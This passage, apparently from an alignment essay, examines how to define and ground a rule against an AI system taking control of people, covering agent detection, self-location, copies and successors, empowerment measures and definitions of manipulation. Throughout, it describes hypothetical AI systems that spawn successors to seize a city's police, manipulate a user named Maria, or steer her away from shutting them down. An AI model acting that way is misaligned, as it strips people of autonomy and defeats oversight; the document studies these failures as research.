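where M_agent is the probability of the observed behavior averaged over all the goals under consideration, and M_device is the same for all the devices.

One experiment compared two kinds of explanation for how a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. In an agent explanation, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons and makes mistakes at some rate. A device explanation is a rule for how the triangle moves, given what is in front of it and which way it last went.

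When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was an agent was below one in a hundred million. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds that it was an agent were more than 900 to 1. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, which it could have reached in 36. When it made a hundred random moves, the probability that it was a device was 92%, though neither "agent" nor "device" explained the moves well. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another. The method classified it as an agent only if agents were allowed to change their goals partway, as people often do.

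The grid had only four possible goals, which makes the method look easier than it would be in practice. An ideal version would consider every device a computer could simulate, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. But one such device is a program that plans toward a goal, so any agent can also be described as a device by adding a description of the planner. The odds in favor of "agent" therefore cannot exceed a limit set by the length of that planner, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing devices for the computing time they need, which makes the limit much weaker.

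This method and the causal test classify some real machines differently. By this method, a thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat the room when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. AlphaGo's policy network, which chooses moves in Go without looking ahead, seems to be a clear agent, because describing it as a device takes a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. By the causal test, a network like this is generally not an agent once its training is over. Kenton and colleagues object that comparing descriptions takes into account only what a system actually does, so it might wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent.

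Neither method excludes animals or companies, and even bacteria are hard to classify. In a 2022 episode of the podcast AXRP, Wentworth says that biologists describe *E. coli* as gathering information, keeping an internal model and making decisions. But the models biologists use are simple equations for how the cell changes over time.

Both methods also need someone to draw the boundaries first. Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system with known inputs and outputs. The result of the causal test depends on which variables the modeler includes. If the modeler leaves out the cheese, for example, the test gives the mouse's goal as being in a particular square. A detailed model of the physical world has no such boundaries marked.

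### Searching physics for agents

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a way to find agents in a model without specifying their boundaries by hand. It builds on Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which describes an agent whose hypotheses cover both the physical state of the universe and the outputs of computer programs. Given such a hypothesis, an operation called the bridge transform determines which programs the universe is running.

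On this approach, the universe is running a program if the world would look different had the program's output been different. Take a program that checks whether some enormous number is prime. If a mathematician has run it and published the answer, a different output would have led to a different publication, so the universe is running the program. If no trace of the answer exists anywhere, the universe isn't running it. For this to work, the agent has to be uncertain about the output without expressing that uncertainty as a single probability, because ordinary probabilities imply that more or less every program is always running.

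Kosoy then gives each running program a score for how well it pursues a goal. If G is the program and U is a utility function, the score is

g(G | U) = −log₂ Pr(a random policy does at least as well as G by U)

where a policy is a complete rule for what to do in every situation. If one random policy in a million does as well as G, then g is about 20 bits. This alone would make anything an agent, because a table is perfect at the goal of being exactly that table. The score therefore has to exceed K(U), the goal's Kolmogorov complexity. A goal that describes one particular table in full is so long that the penalty outweighs the table's perfect score.

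The penalty might fail for something that makes enough choices. If a person makes N yes-or-no choices, the goal "do exactly what this brain would do" scores N bits minus the length of a description of the brain. If N is large enough, this goal could outscore any simpler goal that the person pursues imperfectly, and the system would conclude that people want only to act like themselves. It isn't clear that a human life contains that many choices.

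Kosoy's AI alignment proposal, PreDCA, uses these tools to find the people an AI system should help. The system first looks for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. These include the person who switched it on, but also a cat that could have chewed through the power cable and any distant aliens that could have invaded Earth beforehand. The system therefore has to pick out the humans among its precursors. Kosoy suggests classifying them using each agent's agency score, its apparent computing power, and a very rough model of humans based on neuroscience. She had no concrete plan for making this classifier good enough, because it would need knowledge from outside computer science.

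She also suggests choosing the precursor in closest causal contact with the system, such as a user who sees every symbol it displays. That might identify the user without defining "human", but the control rule is supposed to protect everyone, including people who have never heard of the system.

The underlying theory also requires that running more programs never makes the world worse, which its creators consider the strongest objection to it. This makes the destruction of the universe always the worst possible outcome. Human preferences don't seem to work like this, since people can easily imagine fates worse than death. When a reader asked how the theory could describe humans, Kosoy answered that she didn't know and listed several possibilities, some of them strange. The requirement also seems to conflict with the control rule, because it implies that creating an extra person who lives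 under the system's control can't be worse than not creating that person.

### Why AIXI has no self

The system itself can also be hard to pick out, even though there is only one and its designers built it. AIXI, the theoretical agent described earlier, has nothing in its model for "this system" to refer to. It is outside all of the programs that serve as its hypotheses. None of them can contain an exact copy of AIXI, because a computer could run any of these programs but could not run AIXI. A hypothesis could describe the server that AIXI runs on, but it would not mark that server as the thing making the choices. If AIXI considered a plan that destroyed the server, the hypothesis would normally keep supplying percepts for the actions AIXI took afterwards.

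Kosoy and Appel call agents of this kind "cartesian", because they treat the mind as separate from the physical world. Such an agent takes its own existence for granted, so it can't count that existence as evidence for a theory that explains where it came from. It may also expect strange things to happen when someone throws a towel over its camera. "Every pixel goes black" is simple to describe in terms of the agent's percepts, so a hypothesis in which the world behaves differently after that event is only slightly longer than one in which it doesn't. In physical terms, covering a camera with a towel is an ordinary event.

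The laws of physics don't single out any observer, so they don't determine which camera belongs to the agent. One remedy is to add bridge rules to each hypothesis. A bridge rule translates the physical state of the universe into the agent's percepts, for example by converting the light at a certain point into pixel values. Another rule translates the agent's choices into movements of a particular motor. "This system" could then refer to whatever lies between that camera and that motor.

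Kosoy and Appel think the bridge rule is probably longer than the laws of physics. A rule for a robot's camera is about as hard to write as one for a cloud of dust, so the agent starts out thinking it is about as likely to be the dust as the robot. An agent like AIXI would learn even a thousand-bit rule after relatively few mistaken predictions, but AIXI has unlimited computing power. Extra bits can slow a practical learner much more. For example, if an agent has to guess a binary password of n digits and learns only whether each guess was right, the time it needs grows like 2ⁿ. A 20-digit password takes only 20 bits to write down, but there are more than a million possibilities.

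The AI system could also locate itself in the wrong place. Kosoy and Appel imagine a powerful agent in a hypothetical universe running simulations of the system's surroundings, designed so that the bridge rule for the simulation is simpler than the one for the real world. The system might then become confident that it is inside the simulation, and act in ways that benefit that agent. "This system" would refer to a computation in the wrong universe, and "humans" would refer to simulated people.

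In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the agent finds itself by looking for its own source code. It uses the bridge transform to work out which programs the universe is running, and locates itself wherever its code is among them. It therefore needs no separate bridge rule, and it treats itself as one more thing in the world.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems an agent faces when it is part of the world it reasons about. The agent's model has to fit inside that world, so it can't be a complete copy of it. The agent also has to see itself as a physical system made of parts that other things can modify and that can work against one another. A rough model of itself may still be useful. For instance, an agent could predict its own actions as well as its percepts, and treat itself as something it is uncertain about. It could then reason about other agents that run similar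 programs, since what it learns about its own behavior is also evidence about theirs.

A self-model that is good enough for predictions may not be good enough for the control rule. A person can predict their own behavior without deciding whether a future duplicate would be them. But once the system can copy itself, applying the rule requires deciding whether a copy would be the same system.

### Copies and successors

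Suppose a system writes a new program, starts it on a rented server and shuts itself down. The new program then takes control of a city's police. If `THIS_SYSTEM` refers only to the original program, the function returns false and the system loses no utility. The rule therefore has to cover copies, successors and at least some of the other programs the system writes.

Defining the system by its code covers exact copies, wherever they run. The definition fails as soon as the system changes one line, so the designers would have to specify how similar two programs must be to count as the same system. Comparing behavior instead of code would not always work, because no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs always behave alike. The definition can also include too much. If thieves steal a copy and use it to control people, the original may be unable to stop them. The rule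 is then broken whatever the original does, so the penalty no longer affects its choices.

Hardware is easy to identify but a poor guide to what people mean by "this system". Companies often move programs between machines, so a system defined by its hardware could stop meeting the definition by changing servers, and a program that somebody else runs on the old machine would meet it.

Causal descent looks more promising, because it follows the system's influence through any number of changes to its code or hardware. We could reverse Kosoy's test for precursors and count something as a successor if the system could have prevented it from existing. That would cover the program on the rented server, but also a child whose parents met because of the system's travel advice. If that child became a prison guard, "this system" would be in control of prisoners by this definition.

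The causal test for agents suggests a narrower version. A thermostat and its designers together count as an agent because the designers would have built a different thermostat if heaters worked differently. A program could count as part of the system if the system would have written it differently had the program's effects been different. The child no longer counts, because the travel advice didn't depend on what the child would go on to do. The program that took over the police still counts if the system designed it to do that.

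Ordinary programming work is harder to classify. If a customer asks the system for software to schedule shifts in a warehouse, the system will write it to suit that warehouse, and would have written something else for a hospital. The software then counts as part of the system even though the customer runs it, and when it assigns employees their shifts, the system counts as giving them orders. The designers could exclude software written at someone's request, but then anyone who wanted the system to take control of people could ask it for a program that did so.

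The same test can treat a system and the people it serves as one agent. Kenton and colleagues consider a robot that shares a human's goal but has to learn it by watching the human. Because their procedure distinguishes agents by their goals, it assigns the decisions of both to a single agent. They call this result incorrect and hope to fix it. Until they do, a system whose goals perfectly matched its user's would count as the same agent as the user, so a rule against one controlling the other could not apply.

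The number of agents can depend on the level of detail too. One common design for reinforcement learning has an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which predicts how much reward each action will bring. The procedure finds two agents in a detailed model of this machine, because the actor follows the critic's predictions and the critic tries to make them accurate, but it finds only one in a coarser model. The difference matters for safety because, as Kenton and colleagues show, a plausible diagram that treats only the critic as an agent leads to the false conclusion that the machine isn't trying to influence the world.

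The choice of boundary is even less obvious for a language model. "This system" could mean the file of numbers that training produced, one conversation that uses the file, or all the conversations running at once on thousands of machines. A rule about one conversation would miss a takeover in which each conversation played a small part, while a rule about the file would hold the model responsible for whatever strangers do with a copy. Kenton and colleagues would generally say that when a network no longer changes, the agent is the training process. On that view, "this system" seems to include the company that trained the network and the people who work there.

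## What counts as taking control of someone?

A system that can find every human in its model, and find itself, still can't apply the control rule until someone defines the relation between them. Consider five things that a household AI system could do to Maria, who lives with it:

- It locks the front door so that she can't leave.
- It tells her that a button turns on the porch light, when pressing it actually transfers her savings to a stranger.
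- It gives her accurate facts about her bank, and she decides to move her savings elsewhere.
- It spends months changing what she wants, until she has no wish to go out or to manage her own money.
- It handles her bills, medicine and heating so well that after ten years she couldn't get through a week without it.

Most people would say that the system takes control of Maria when it locks the door, lies about the button or changes what she wants, but not when it tells her about the bank. They would probably disagree about whether the ten years of good service count as taking control.

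Under the simplest definition, a system controls people when it causes them to act differently. All five cases then count as control, and so does telling Maria that the shop is closed, because she goes home instead. Nearly everything a system says to anyone affects what they do, so `takes_control` would return true for almost every outcome and the penalty would be useless, as it was when laboratory cells counted as human.

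"Overrides their choice" is closer to what people mean, but it requires an account of what the person would otherwise have chosen. Nobody forced Maria to press the button, so the lie overrode her choice only in the sense that she would have chosen differently if she had known the truth. But she would also have chosen differently if she had never heard the facts about her bank. To distinguish the lie from the facts, the definition has to compare her choice with the one she would have made knowing the truth, and somebody has to decide how much of the truth that includes. When the system changes what she wants, the definition also has to specify whether her earlier or later wishes count. Asking her afterwards doesn't help, because a brainwashed person is by definition happy to have been brainwashed, as the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes points out in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are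 simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. The system may also never have overridden a choice in ten years of good service, since Maria agreed to every step.

### Measuring what a person can do

A designer could avoid these comparisons by ignoring what Maria chooses and measuring how much she is able to do. The best-known measure of this kind is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later. Channel capacity comes from the theory of communication, where it is the most information that a line can carry. Here Maria's actions are the message, and the later state of the world is what arrives at the other end:

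E(s) = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

A is her action, or a sequence of actions, and S′ is the state that follows. H(S′) is how uncertain an observer is about that state before learning what she did, and H(S′ | A) is how uncertain the observer is afterwards. The difference, called mutual information, is large when her actions strongly affect what happens. The maximum is over all probability distributions she could use to choose her actions.

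Suppose we draw Maria's home as a grid of 16 cells and give her enough time to walk to any of them. If she picks each cell equally often, the observer starts with log₂ 16 = 4 bits of uncertainty and has none left after learning her moves, so her empowerment is 4 bits. If the system locks her in a bedroom of four cells, her empowerment falls to log₂ 4 = 2 bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the general rule that perfect control over N distinguishable states gives log₂ N bits, and no control gives zero. Unreliable control falls in between, so a choice between left and right that goes wrong a quarter of the time, like the mouse's on the icy floor, gives 0.19 bits instead of one.

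The formula uses a maximum because many of a person's actions may do the same thing. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 have the same effect and one has a different effect. If the agent picks an action at random, the mutual information is less than a tenth of a bit. The maximum is one bit, the right answer for a choice between two outcomes, and is reached when the agent picks the one with a different effect half the time. This distribution is only used to measure what is possible, and the agent isn't expected to act this way.

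Empowerment handles the locked door example well. A designer could define taking control of Maria as reducing her empowerment, without mentioning free choice or biology. Salge and Polani discussed this approach at length in 2017 for an AI system that serves one person.

The lie about the button, however, leaves her empowerment unchanged, because pressing the button has the same effect whatever she believes, and the formula doesn't include her beliefs. It doesn't include her desires either. If the system persuades her to spend the rest of her life in an armchair, her empowerment is still 4 bits, because she can still walk to any of the 16 cells. If S′ stands for what her senses register, as in the 2013 definition, the system could even raise her empowerment by giving her a headset and a large simulated world to explore.

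A system that maximized empowerment could also serve people very badly, as Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) show in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. In their example, a person has three moves and four possible goals, and a robot chooses which of two sets of controls will work. The first set is seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about. The person can flip one switch or none on each move, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The second set lets the person reach any one of the four goals on the first, second or third move, or reach none, which gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximizes empowerment therefore chooses the switches, and the person can't reach any of the goals.

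Jacob Cannell, who argued for this kind of objective in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), accepts that it wouldn't rule out manipulation. In a reply to Byrnes, he writes that manipulating people could sometimes be the best way to maximize their long-term potential. He thinks any approach to alignment has to make this trade-off, and that parents already make it with their children.

### Measuring what a person could achieve

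Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, put goals back into the measure. They define a person's power as

W(s) = log₂ Σ V(s, g)^ζ

where the sum runs over every goal g that the person might have. V(s, g) is the probability that the person would achieve g, starting from state s, if they tried. If Maria can certainly achieve any one of k goals, her power is log₂ k bits, so locking her in the bedroom costs her 2 bits here too, if each cell counts as a goal.

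Heitzig and Potham set the exponent ζ above 1 to favor reliable control. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1² + 1² = 2, or one bit. If the choice is instead between two coin tosses, each with two results of its own, the person can reach any of four goals with probability one half. The sum is then 4 × (½)² = 1, or zero bits, because the person can pick which coin to toss but can't guarantee any result.

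V depends on what the person would really do, given their habits, mistakes and limited information, so the measure is sensitive to lies. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface for two goals that delivers the one the person pursues 90% of the time and otherwise fails. If someone swaps the wires and the person keeps using the controls as before, the chance of achieving either goal falls to zero, and the person's power falls without limit. But an observer who knows about the swap can still learn 0.9 bits about what the person wanted, by seeing what they got and inferring the opposite. A measure that tracks only how much outcomes reveal about goals therefore gives both interfaces the same score. Telling Maria the wrong thing about two buttons has the same effect as swapping their wires, so it lowers her power under Heitzig and Potham's measure.

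They also had to decide how to combine the power of many people. If X is the effective number of goals a person can achieve (2 to the power of W), the robot's reward at each moment is

U = −(Σ X^(−ξ))^η

where the sum is over people, ξ is at least 1 and η is greater than 1. Suppose ξ = 1, and Maria and her neighbor can each achieve four goals. The sum inside the brackets is ¼ + ¼ = ½. If the system cuts Maria's options to two, her term alone is ½, so the total is above ½ however many options the neighbor gains. No benefit to the neighbor can make up for it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) makes this an explicit axiom, and adds another under which the arrival of an all-powerful person makes no difference to the total. The cost of taking away Maria's last options grows without limit, which suits a rule against control. But small gains for a million other people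 could still outweigh the loss of half her options.

The measure has more trouble with the two remaining cases. Suppose Maria could achieve 16 goals on her own and can achieve 1,024 with the household system's help, which gives her 10 bits of power. Over ten years she forgets how to do things herself, until she could achieve only four goals without the system. Her power is still 10 bits, because the calculation assumes that the system will keep behaving as it plans to. Her dependence lowers the score only if the system's model includes a real chance that the help will stop. Heitzig and Potham give the robot a reason to make promises by modeling people as cautious planners, who assume the robot will do the worst thing it hasn't committed not to do. A promise of lifelong help would be very valuable to Maria, but it wouldn't make her less dependent.

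Changing what Maria wants affects the score only if it also changes how well she could pursue her other possible goals. Heitzig and Potham designed the robot not to know or guess anyone's actual goals, because preferences change and behavior doesn't fully reveal them. The robot estimates how well Maria would do if she wanted to go out, and the estimate is the same whether or not she wants to. It even has a reason to change her in some ways, since people who reason better can achieve more.

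The result also depends on which goals are on the list. If every pattern of switches on the useless board counted as a goal, a robot using this measure could prefer the board too. Heitzig and Potham hope to base the list on what language models have learned about the goals people generally have, so the designers would still rely on somebody's concept of a human goal. The designers would also have to tell the robot which parts of the world are people and which events are those people's actions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that either measure would be a safe objective on its own.

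### Comparing Maria with the person she would have been

To detect a change in what Maria wants, the definition probably has to refer to her wants directly. The alignment researcher Max Harms proposed a stopgap of this kind in *Formal Faux Corrigibility* (2024). The system predicts what a person's values will be if it carries out a plan, predicts what they would be if it did nothing, and pays a penalty for the difference:

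```
penalty = distance(values(MARIA, plan), values(MARIA, do_nothing))
```

Harms didn't know how to distinguish good influence on people's values from bad, so the penalty covers both. He acknowledged that it would discourage the system from something as harmless as talking about the history of philosophy.

Byrnes thought the drawback would be even greater, because plain facts also change what people want. Harms replied that he meant only terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. He gave the example of a recent drive home, when he learned that an accident had closed the road and took a detour. The news changed his plan but not his values. The system could therefore tell Maria that the shop is closed, but it shouldn't make her care more about pigs by telling her intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes then conceded that he may have overstated the problem. He still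 doubts that he could build a motive around such an abstract distinction in the kind of AI he studies, which would learn roughly as a brain does.

This is the first definition that clearly covers the months spent changing Maria. But it also covers good teaching, and it would cover the stories about pigs even if they were true. Another weakness is that "doing nothing" leaves every other influence in place. If a cult would recruit Maria next month unless the system intervened, the baseline is Maria with a cult member's values. The system would then be penalized for keeping her as she is now, but not for letting the cult recruit her.

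The comparison could instead be with what Maria would conclude after unlimited time to think in good conditions. Pushing her towards those conclusions would then count as counsel, and pushing her away as manipulation. Byrnes thinks this idea is worth exploring, but he isn't sure that such reflection has a definite result, or one that anybody would like. A person with unlimited time to think might go mad.

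A commenter on Byrnes's essay sketches a related proposal by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, but says they have low confidence in the details. The system considers everything it could do, and the future Maria who would result from each option. It takes an action only if these future Marias, taken together, would approve. Suppose it could show her an advertisement so persuasive that anyone who sees it devotes their life to paperclips. A Maria who had seen the advertisement would approve. But in most possible futures she never sees it. Those Marias can ask an honest AI what would have happened if they had seen it, learn that the world would have filled with paperclips, and object. The system therefore doesn't show it to her.

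The designers would have to choose how much weight each future gets. Suppose one experience would make Maria care much more about cats than dogs, and nothing would move her the other way. Whether the future Marias favor cats then depends on how many of them have had the experience, and that number can't be determined from facts about Maria. The commenter expects the proposal to give terrible results for very powerful systems if it relies only on future humans, and better results if people can hand over their judgment to an AI they have good reason to trust.

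### What the system is aiming at

The designers could look at why the system said what it did, instead of comparing versions of Maria. If it told her about her bank because she asked, and would have told her the same things whatever she went on to decide, that seems to be ordinary help. If it chose those facts from hundreds of others because they would make her move her money, it was steering her, even though every word was true. On this view, a system may give people any amount of information, as long as it isn't trying to influence what they end up wanting.

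Byrnes thinks this fits people's intuitions well but would make AI systems much less useful. He wants future systems to work out important and surprising things, especially about how to build more powerful AI safely, and then explain them. He doubts that a system could explain a difficult new idea without caring whether its listeners understood. It would have to notice their confusion and plan how to resolve it. It would therefore be trying to change their beliefs, which affect what they want.

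One commenter suggests that the system could aim for people to understand the evidence and arguments fully, and leave the conclusion to them. If they understood an argument and still rejected it out of prejudice, the system would not try to get around the prejudice. Another commenter would let systems openly influence people's conclusions in some situations. A system that disagreed with the rules its developers were drafting could leave a note explaining its worry, but shouldn't frame the discussion to steer it toward different rules.

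A third commenter proposes testing whether the result of a conversation depends on who is listening, without reference to aims. An AI system whose goal is a world full of pink ponies will change its arguments to suit each listener, but an outsider who knows nothing about the listener can predict how every conversation will end, whereas people given honest advice would often reach different decisions. The test correctly identifies the pony system as taking control, but it would also count a good arithmetic teacher, whose students all end up believing that 7 × 8 is 56. The commenter recognizes that good advice should sometimes lead everyone to the same answer.

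All of these ideas make control depend on the system's reasoning as well as on what happens to Maria. For example, someone might advise a friend to play a slot machine, saying that a fault makes it pay out extra jackpots. They are helping if they believe this, but manipulating if they know the friend will run out of money before a jackpot comes. The machine, the words and the losses could be identical in both cases. `takes_control` would therefore need a record of why the system acted as well as a description of the outcome.

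### Does the concept depend on free will?

Byrnes suspects that the search for a definition keeps failing because the everyday concept rests on a false picture of the mind.

People and animals often surprise us, and Byrnes suggests that we mistake our surprise for a property of the creature. Sometimes we can't predict the movements but can predict the result. Someone's hand could take many paths to a coffee mug, but we know that they will end up drinking the coffee. We then say that they want it, and we imagine that the wanting starts in them and has no earlier cause. We think of ourselves the same way. An explanation of where a desire came from makes it feel less like our own. For example, when Byrnes thinks about the hormone that an empty stomach releases, he can feel a little like its puppet.

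According to Byrnes, we judge who controlled an action by tracing its causes back until we reach somebody's free will. When Maria presses the button because someone lied to her about it, we trace the action past her and conclude that the liar was in control. When she leaves her bank after reading accurate information, we stop at her. We also tend to call an influence "counsel" if we like the result and "manipulation" if we don't.

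But the tracing never reaches an uncaused will. Maria's decision about the bank had causes too, such as her upbringing, her mood that morning and the order in which she read the facts. A concept can still be sound if the picture behind it is false. Intuitive physics is wrong in places, yet many of its ideas correspond to precise ones in real physics. Byrnes searched the alignment literature for a precise counterpart to "manipulation" and found none that solved his problem. One candidate was Abram Demski's "Vingean agency", which describes an agent whose results are easier to predict than its actions. But if an AI system brainwashed Maria into wanting paperclips above all else, and she pursued them cleverly enough, she would still be an agent by that test.

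Byrnes also expects the concept to break down for a system that understands people well. A person balancing a pile of rocks has no notion of letting the rocks decide for themselves, and a system that could predict Maria's response to every sentence it might say would be in much the same position with her. The diamond maximizer faced a similar problem when it discovered nuclear physics, but its designers could at least say what a carbon atom was in terms of the new physics.

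A system might keep the everyday concept anyway, as people do. Byrnes notices that the moon seems to follow him when he walks at night, but this illusion wouldn't cause trouble if he worked at NASA, because he wouldn't use it to calculate a trajectory. He finds the comparison worrying because a capable system would likewise plan with its accurate model of people, while "manipulation" would belong to a different model that played no part in its plans. People who become good at influencing others aren't a reassuring example either, since they mostly use the skill and call it inspiration or leadership. A system whose goals were to make paperclips, respect social norms and avoid manipulation could shift the norms a little at a time and classify each step as helpful advice.

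He concedes that an early system with human-like intuitions about free will might do a lot of useful work before any of this became a problem. His argument is about AI that learns the way a brain does, and he offers no opinion on language models.

### What survives without free will

Several commenters on the essay thought that Byrnes had given up too much. One pointed out that control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with thermostats and autopilots, defines control without referring to free will. A system controls for something if it acts to push the gap between the current value and a target, called the error signal, towards zero.

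The same question applies to Maria. If she began to lean towards staying with her bank, would the household system push back, and try something else if that failed? A system that locks the door and then bars the window when she tries to climb out is controlling for where she is, and one that changes its approach whenever her old wishes return is controlling for what she wants. This is close to a usable definition, though it also covers a doctor who keeps finding new ways to persuade a patient to take insulin. Byrnes agrees that precise notions like this exist and overlap with the everyday concept. He maintains that the everyday concept also has an incoherent part, and sees no contradiction between the two claims.

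Another commenter defined deception using only beliefs and preferences. A deceives H if A tells H falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give H false beliefs, and H then acts on those beliefs in a way that serves A's preferences. This definition covers the lie about the button and doesn't require any choice to be uncaused. Byrnes answered that people might be thinking in terms of free will even when they don't mention it in a particular example. The commenter replied that beliefs and preferences, like most scientific concepts, are high-level descriptions of a physical system, and that this doesn't make them mistaken.

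The definition doesn't cover changes to what Maria wants, since she might end up with no false beliefs. Someone with vague preferences can be steered using only true statements, even as their beliefs become more accurate. For this reason, another commenter proposed two standards. Honesty would be enough when a system helps people predict the results of their choices, but the system would need explicit consent before changing their preferences. The commenter would probably agree to be made to enjoy salads more than burgers, but would want to be asked first. Consent is an imperfect safeguard, because the person giving it is predicting that the change will turn out well. Many people have agreed to coaching or therapy and later decided that the coach or therapist manipulated them.

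The most ambitious reply is an argument that a precise notion must exist, even though nobody has found it. General intelligence seems to work by breaking problems into smaller ones and assigning them to parts of itself. A part working on one of these smaller problems could often do better by taking over the other parts and making them work on it too. If the parts did this all the time, the system could never finish anything complicated. Any capable mind must therefore have some way of stopping its parts from manipulating one another, and perhaps the same principle would apply between an AI system and a person.

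Byrnes doubts that minds have separate parts in this sense. When he hurries to dry a wet sweater before an evening out, he still remembers that he wants to look nice, so he doesn't shrink it in a hot dryer. He concludes only that an AI should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind in the same way, which many people already consider the obvious plan. The commenter replied that people do lose sight of their larger goals when they get absorbed in a smaller one. Whoever is right, the argument leaves the principle unspecified, so no one could write it into `takes_control`.

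### Leaving the line to human judgment

If no definition is good enough, people could decide case by case. One commenter agrees with Byrnes that there is no sharp line between manipulation and help, because people's long-term wishes aren't settled. But the commenter expects human judgment to draw a good enough line. Maria could tell the system not to do anything she would consider manipulation, and to tell her about borderline cases. If it reported, "I like pink ponies, so I keep presenting futures that make them look appealing," she could allow this or forbid it. She might not get the future she would like most, but she would probably be quite satisfied with the result.

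This works only if the system wants to follow the instruction more than it wants ponies. If the wish for ponies is strong, another commenter writes, the system could look for approaches that Maria would condemn if she read about them in advance but wouldn't recognize as manipulation once they were under way. It could steer her away from asking the question that would make her shut it down, or arrange for someone else to ask it. It could choose plans that sound harmless even when described honestly. Byrnes has a slower version in mind. If people's judgment sets the limit and can drift over the years, a patient system can shift that judgment, and so move the limit, without ever crossing it.

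Human judgment also has to cover actions that nobody has thought of yet. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a far more intelligent system would have options that human concepts fit badly. He illustrates this with stories about humans who serve ants. In one, the ants' way of life is sacred and the humans may not change it, so the ants stay in their hills and live as they always have. Although the ants don't know what a planet is, the humans have filled other planets with laboratories devoted to protecting them, have begun to deal with dangerous meteorites, and are working out how to move the Earth to safety as the sun ages.

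By most of the definitions above, the ants in the story are free, because nobody has locked them in, lied to them or altered what they want. But they depend on humans more than Maria depends on her household system. If the ants had written a rule against taking control of ants, it would have been about anteaters and blocked tunnels, and would not have covered whether humans were allowed to move the Earth.

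## How much information does the grounding take?

Some people suspect that a machine would need roughly a human brain's worth of information before it could apply a rule about humans. The claim has no standard form. In one forum exchange about how long a program for a "friendly" superintelligence would have to be, one participant put the upper limit at the information in all human brains, and expected it to compress a great deal. Another guessed that a single "averaged" brain might be enough. A third objected that even a copy of every brain would fall short, because the program would also need instructions for getting a goal out of them. Someone else asked why the program should contain brains at all, since it only had to recognize humans and could then learn what they wanted.

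They were partly talking about different quantities:

- A free-standing recognizer takes raw data about the world and reports whether the system has taken control of anyone. It has to contain everything it needs to know about people.
- A pointer selects a concept inside a world model that the system has already learned.
- A description of what people want tells the system which outcomes are good for them, a much bigger job than noticing control.
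- The computation needed to apply any of these is a matter of running time, and a very short program can take longer than the age of the universe to finish.

### How much a brain holds

A human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits, so the whole genome comes to 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes.

Researchers usually estimate a brain's capacity by counting its synapses, the connections between neurons, whose strengths change as a person learns. A common estimate is 10¹⁴. Researchers at the Salk Institute who measured synapses in rats could distinguish 24 sizes, which gives log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits per synapse. By these figures, a human brain holds about 58 terabytes, or 75,000 times as much as the genome.

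Both numbers are capacities, and the amount of information actually stored may be much smaller. To fill 58 terabytes in 30 years, a person would have to store about 61 kilobytes every second. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer used memory experiments to estimate that an adult retains about a billion bits of learned information, or 125 megabytes. "As complex as a brain" could therefore mean anywhere from a fraction of a genome to tens of thousands of genomes.

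A rule about people in general also doesn't need a separate description of each person. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* argues that human brains are more alike than different, so someone with a full description of one person could describe another fairly briefly.

### Recognizing control from scratch

A recognizer can be short if its mistakes don't matter. One forum commenter suggested defining "paperclip" by collecting a million paperclips from different manufacturers, keeping the 10,000 most alike, and accepting anything that resembles them as closely as they resemble one another. This would reject many real paperclips, but a machine that only has to make paperclips doesn't need to recognize them all. Another commenter applied the same method to people. The instructions are just as short, but anyone too unlike the 10,000 chosen people wouldn't count as a person, so the control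 rule wouldn't protect them.

The examples also add to the length. Ten thousand photographs of 100 kilobytes each take up a gigabyte, more than the genome. A detector trained on them can be much smaller. Software that finds people in ordinary photographs fits in a few megabytes, far less information than it takes to describe a brain, though it would do badly on most of the hard cases, such as emulations and patients in a coma.

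The case for a brain-sized recognizer is better for "taking control". Most attempts to define control compare what people do with what they would otherwise have done. For Maria and her household system, the function might look like this:

```
def overrides_choice(plan):
    actual = predict(MARIA, plan)
    informed = predict(MARIA, plan, knows_the_truth=True)
    return actual != informed
```

Nearly all of the difficulty is in `predict`. Predicting what Maria would do if she knew the truth about her bank requires knowledge of money, language, trust and how tired people read small print. A free-standing version of `predict` must contain all of this knowledge. If it had to be right about any person in any situation, it would be close to a general model of a human mind.

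The control rule may not need that much accuracy. In a discussion of how machines might infer human goals, one commenter suggested modeling only the values that matter for catastrophic or disempowering actions. A fairly simple description of a few human limitations might then remove most of the risk, even if it couldn't help a system decide what kind of city people would like. A recognizer that looked only for locked doors, seized bank accounts and disabled off switches could be quite short, but it would miss anything that works by persuasion, such as the months spent changing what Maria wants.

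### Rational behavior plus noise

A shorter description of people might specify their goals and the mistakes they make. This is the idea behind inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer goals from behavior. Many of these methods treat mistakes as random noise and assume that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to its value. If tea is worth 2 to someone and coffee is worth 1, the person picks tea with probability e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73.

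Real mistakes are often systematic. If someone eats a doughnut every morning and regrets it every afternoon, this model implies that they value doughnuts highly, and each further doughnut strengthens that inference.

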